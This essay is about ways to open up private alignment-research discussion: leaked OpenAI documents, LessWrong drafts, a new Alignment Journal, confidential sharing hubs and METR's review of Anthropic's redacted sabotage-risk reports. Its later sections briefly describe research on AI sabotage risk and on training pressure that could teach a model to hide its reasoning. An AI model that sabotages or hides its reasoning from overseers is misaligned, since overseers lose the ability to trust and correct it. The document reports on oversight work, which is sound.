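OpenAI's defenders can point out that the main sources of these documents now compete with it. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab and Amodei runs Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that OpenAI's board held a call with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after Altman's removal in November 2023 to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

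The dates weaken this objection. Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever wrote his memo months before he founded a company. Commercial rivalry might explain why somebody passed the documents on, but not why the two men wrote them. Sutskever had another motive, though. He told the lawyers that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He already thought that the board should dismiss Altman when he collected the screenshots to make his case, and nobody had asked him to include examples of Altman telling the truth.

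Ilya Sutskever later changed his mind about dismissing Sam Altman and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. In his deposition, he called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. A historian who had only the leaked pages of his memo would not know that he came to regret how he used them, though his regret doesn't make the memo false.

The risk of leaks also affects what people write. Sutskever, for example, sent his memo as a disappearing email to keep it from spreading. If this had worked, the directors would have had only their memories of 52 pages of screenshots, and the public only rumors. When staff talk in person instead, both outsiders and colleagues lose out, because a researcher who joins the team a year later has no record of the conversation.

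Senior managers can also avoid creating records, and often have more reason to. WilmerHale's inquiry produced no written report, so nobody could leak one, but Altman also had none to show people if the investigators concluded that he had been honest about safety.

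## How can private discussion be opened up without losing its benefits?

Researchers keep drafts private to save time, to avoid embarrassment, to limit the spread of hazardous information, or because their employer requires it. Nobody has found a way to open up discussion that addresses all four reasons, so each method tried so far suits only some drafts.

### Publishing a draft together with its comments

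In the 2019 discussion that Wei Dai started, Raemon of the LessWrong team said the main thing Google Docs lacked was a button to publish a finished text with all its comments. The team was thinking about making LessWrong posts work more like Google Docs, so that organizations could write internal documents there and easily release them later. Raemon warned that this would take a lot of work and did not promise it soon.

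LessWrong's shareable drafts now do much of this, but when an author publishes the text, the comments still don't come with it.

Getting commenters to agree to publication is probably harder than building the software. Suppose twenty people comment on a draft and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty agree is only 12%. The author could leave out those who refuse, but a thread among three people would have only a 73% chance of remaining intact. If people know from the start that their comments may become public, they may also write as cautiously as they would on a forum, without the frankness that made the private draft useful.

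Asking afterwards for permission to publish avoids some of this, but somebody has to ask and edit. Open Philanthropy did it for Carlsmith's reviewers and MIRI for its Discord transcripts, and both had staff available for the work. Someone writing an ordinary draft could do it on a smaller scale, for example by picking the three or four strongest objections, asking the people who made them for permission, and publishing them under the post with replies. Readers would then see good objections that the author rejected.

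### Lowering the standard for a post

Another approach is to make it acceptable to post rough work. The EA Forum has held "Draft Amnesty" events, inviting users to post unfinished drafts with a warning that the text is unpolished. LessWrong has "quick takes", short posts that appear as comments on a user's own page. Only that user can start a thread there, but others can reply. One such page, *evhub's Shortform* (evhub, 2022), has 324 comments, including replies from Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Wei Dai.

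Rough posts take less time to polish, but they may do little to reduce the fear of a public dispute. In the earlier example of a researcher who spots a flaw in a colleague's draft, commenting in public took 54 extra minutes, including 24 to allow for the risk of a dispute. If a quick take needs 15 minutes of writing instead of 40, the extra time falls to 29 minutes, and the researcher finds it worthwhile if they value other people's time at 12% of their own, instead of 22%. But a rough comment is easier to misread. If the chance of a dispute doubles, the extra time rises to 53 minutes and almost all of the gain disappears. A label such as "unfinished" therefore helps mainly if it makes readers more forgiving.

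Lower publication standards work best when the author's main problem is perfectionism. In 2018, for example, MIRI could have released Yudkowsky's requirements for an AGI project if it had been willing to publish them unpolished.

Company researchers can also adapt an internal document for the public. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), posted in November 2025, is a version of a text written for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. It argues that current models are fairly well aligned but that alignment may become much harder. In the post, evhub thanks 19 people, including Jan Leike and Chris Olah, and it drew about 100 public comments. Readers can't tell what evhub removed or softened, but they got the argument while it was still current.

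AI companies' research blogs, such as OpenAI's, give staff a regular place to publish informal work. Some posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog are more formal. One from 2026 tests whether AI agents can work as automated researchers and train failings such as deception out of other models, and it has citations and numbered figures like a conference paper.

Researchers can publish on these blogs without waiting the months that a journal might take. But the company still decides what its staff may publish, so outsiders are least likely to see research that would embarrass the company or help a competitor.

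### A journal for alignment research

When the Alignment Forum launched in 2018, its founders said that 20 years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, they said an online forum seemed more promising because it allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

Another group has now decided that the field does need a journal. *An Alignment Journal*, a post about the journal's planned features, says that feedback on forums is very uneven and that only the most popular work gets deep expert review. The founders also think that machine learning conferences reward short-term gains in capabilities, and that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. They want to bring together academics, company researchers and independent researchers, and to show outsiders which results are worth their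 attention.

The journal reviews papers as follows:

1. The author posts a public preprint and submits it.
2. The journal lists the paper on its website, where researchers can volunteer to review it. Editors also look for reviewers themselves, and usually invite no more than one of those the author suggests.
3. The reviewers and the author discuss the paper in private. The reviewers are anonymous at this stage.
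4. If the editors accept the paper, the journal by default names the reviewers. It also publishes a short "reviewer abstract" in which one or more of them describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. An author who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper.

This keeps some of the frankness of a private document while giving the public something to read. It also leaves the author with little say in who the critics are.

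The founders plan to pay reviewers. Under one possible schedule, they would pay $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with $100 more for each week the review is early and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper that arrives two weeks early and includes the abstract would earn $1,500. The founders think an average of $3,000 per paper is reasonable, so 100 papers a year would cost $300,000. Reviewers who work for governments often can't accept payment, but they could have the money donated to charity.

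A smaller trial at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference cost about $850 per paper. Its organizers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the reviewer abstracts, but there were few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors' responses after the conference. When the organizers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so their account gives little evidence about whether payment improved the reviews.

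According to *The Alignment Journal*, its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus until they adopt formal rules. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, don't normally handle papers, but one of them may hear complaints against the editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year.

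MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* in October that anyone could submit to the journal. The journal's homepage lists four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled, and no published papers. It is too early to judge the quality of its reviews.

Even if it succeeds, the journal will do little to open up private drafts. Authors must normally make their papers public before submitting them, so someone who wants confidential criticism first still needs friends or contacts. The editors also turn away position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and are unlikely to review work on governance for now. The journal welcomes counterexamples and any conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong", so the Alignment Research Center's report on the tampered camera would probably have fitted, but Cotra's forecast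 probably would not have. If the editors reject a paper, its author can't publish the reviewers' objections, although the reviewers may post their own comments.

The journal may be more useful to people writing review articles and position papers, which arXiv's computer science section doesn't accept before peer review. The journal makes exceptions to its preprint rule for types of paper that a repository doesn't allow, so it could review such a paper before it is posted on arXiv. One of the journal's four current papers, a survey of the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, is close to this type.

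Authors without contacts can also get private criticism from AI. The founders are considering giving reviewers reports from specialized services such as Refine.ink. They say a Refine.ink report takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50. A newcomer could buy the same report before posting a draft and catch some embarrassing mistakes without asking anyone for a favor. The report wouldn't help them hear about other people's drafts, and an author worried about information hazards would have to trust the service with the text.

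### Sharing sensitive work with selected outsiders

Lower standards and faster review don't make a dangerous idea safer to publish. For such work, some researchers have proposed giving more people access without making it public.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposed a central hub that would have let contributors submit anything from a question to a full paper with code, and set a minimum level of access for each item. Only a handful of people could read the most sensitive material. A single scale of access levels wouldn't be enough, because a company might trust a reader with dangerous research but not want that reader's employer, a competitor, to see it. Readers would sign confidentiality contracts.

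The hub depended on people who could see several groups' work and tell them when they were duplicating work or could help one another. Nobody was eager to do this, and the people trusted enough to do it are mostly busy with their own research. The proposal's author also expected large organizations to submit only what they would publish openly. If so, the hub would miss much of what outsiders most want to see. The contracts might also lead a company to treat anyone who had read a rival's secrets as legally tainted and refuse to work with them.

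A simpler version came from the LessWrong user who asked in 2023 whether secrecy had made independent research ineffective. A safety lab, or several together, would open its internal documents and chat to outsiders who signed a nondisclosure agreement and accepted limits on publishing and on working for competitors. The outsiders would not be paid. This would need fewer coordinators, but the user conceded that few people might join, because academics want to publish.

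A private group is more likely to have a leak as it grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Organizers therefore must either keep the group small, which still excludes most outsiders, or share only material that would do little harm if leaked.

One commenter wanted an encrypted or even paper library, because developers might train a future AI on public discussions of how to control it. The proposal's author agreed that keeping such material off easily copied websites was worth the small effort, but didn't want to make the hub much harder to use for that reason.

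### Letting an outsider read what the public can't

Anthropic and the testing nonprofit METR have tried a narrower arrangement, in which a company writes a confidential report, lets an outside group read all of it, and publishes a version with some passages removed. The outside group then publishes its view of the report and the removals.

They first did this in 2025 for a report on sabotage risk, the risk that an AI system acts on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described it as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its safety policy. Anthropic published the report on October 28, 2025, along with an internal review and one by METR.

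According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on August 20, when Anthropic sent a small METR team the full draft with the proposed cuts marked. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel. The team also read the unredacted internal review and later got permission to share information with the rest of METR's core staff.

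METR asked Anthropic to confirm each assumption on a checklist that METR's conclusions would depend on. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish the completed checklist or directly verify some figures for Anthropic's computing use.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had at first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of which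 were new.

METR judged the cuts by four tests:

- **Scope.** How much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of information was it?
- **Justification.** Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
- **Balance.** Did the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality.** Did any of the missing information bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

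METR found the cuts relatively small and reasonable. They covered details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. Each cut was marked where it occurred, so readers knew nothing was missing elsewhere. But METR asked Anthropic to summarize some hidden evidence about differences between models, because METR's conclusions relied on it, and Anthropic added a description.

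A nondisclosure agreement with METR gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication. Both sides informally understood that the check was meant to prevent leaks, and METR says Anthropic changed nothing.

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the arrangement as a way to publish risk reports without leaking secrets. The post also says METR verified the claims that Anthropic based on confidential evidence, which is too generous. METR read that evidence and found it mostly convincing, but it interviewed only one employee and took some of the numbers on trust.

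### Later risk reports

Anthropic repeated the arrangement for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in early 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the public version left out five passages. Anthropic labeled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the label on the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. It accepted all five cuts, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The omitted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

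Besides the five cuts, the public was missing Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. Some of them led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious, and METR marked where this had happened and sometimes explained why. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment in the report had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than the published score. METR told readers this and added that it now thought other experiments might have undetected problems too.

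METR (2026) published two reviews in March, one of the report that Anthropic first sent in February and one of a revised version from March 3. It recommended the review of the February version, which let readers see its objections as they stood before Anthropic responded. When drafts circulate in the ordinary way, the author's revisions usually hide the original objections.

METR's ratings don't suggest that it was gentle with Anthropic, even though it has some reason to be because it depends on the company for access. It fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated in 2025, compared with 9 of 15 in its review of the February 2026 version, but it accepted the main conclusion both times. METR finished the second review weeks after the model's public release, so the review could not have delayed the release.

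When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it could draw on the confidential material from its previous review. Reviewers who return to the same company need less background each time, but outsiders come to depend more on one group's judgment.

The company also decides what the reviewer looks at, as OpenAI did with the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

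### Choosing between the methods

The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has compared these methods directly.

| Method | Cost to authors | Protection of sensitive details | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a draft with its comments | Moderate, mostly for permissions and editing | Low | High |
| Quick takes and unfinished drafts | Low | None | High |
| Company research blogs | Low to moderate | High, because the company chooses what to post | High for what it posts |
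| Alignment Journal | Moderate to high | None for the paper, some for the review | High for accepted papers |
| Confidential hub | Low for contributors, high for coordinators | High while the group is small | Low |
| Outside review of a redacted report | High | High | One group sees everything, the public sees most of it |

Researchers could use the least time-consuming parts of METR's arrangement for ordinary drafts. If only two paragraphs of a twenty-page draft are hazardous, the researcher could publish the rest, mark where text was removed, and ask a reader with no stake in the work to state publicly what kind of material is missing and whether the argument depends on it. This would take an extra hour or two, compared with ten weeks for the first Anthropic review. It wouldn't work if the hazardous idea were the main point of the draft.

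Many drafts are harmless and stay private only because their authors moved on. Forum software could deal with some of these by prompting the author, a year after the last edit, to publish the draft as it is, keep it private or delete it.
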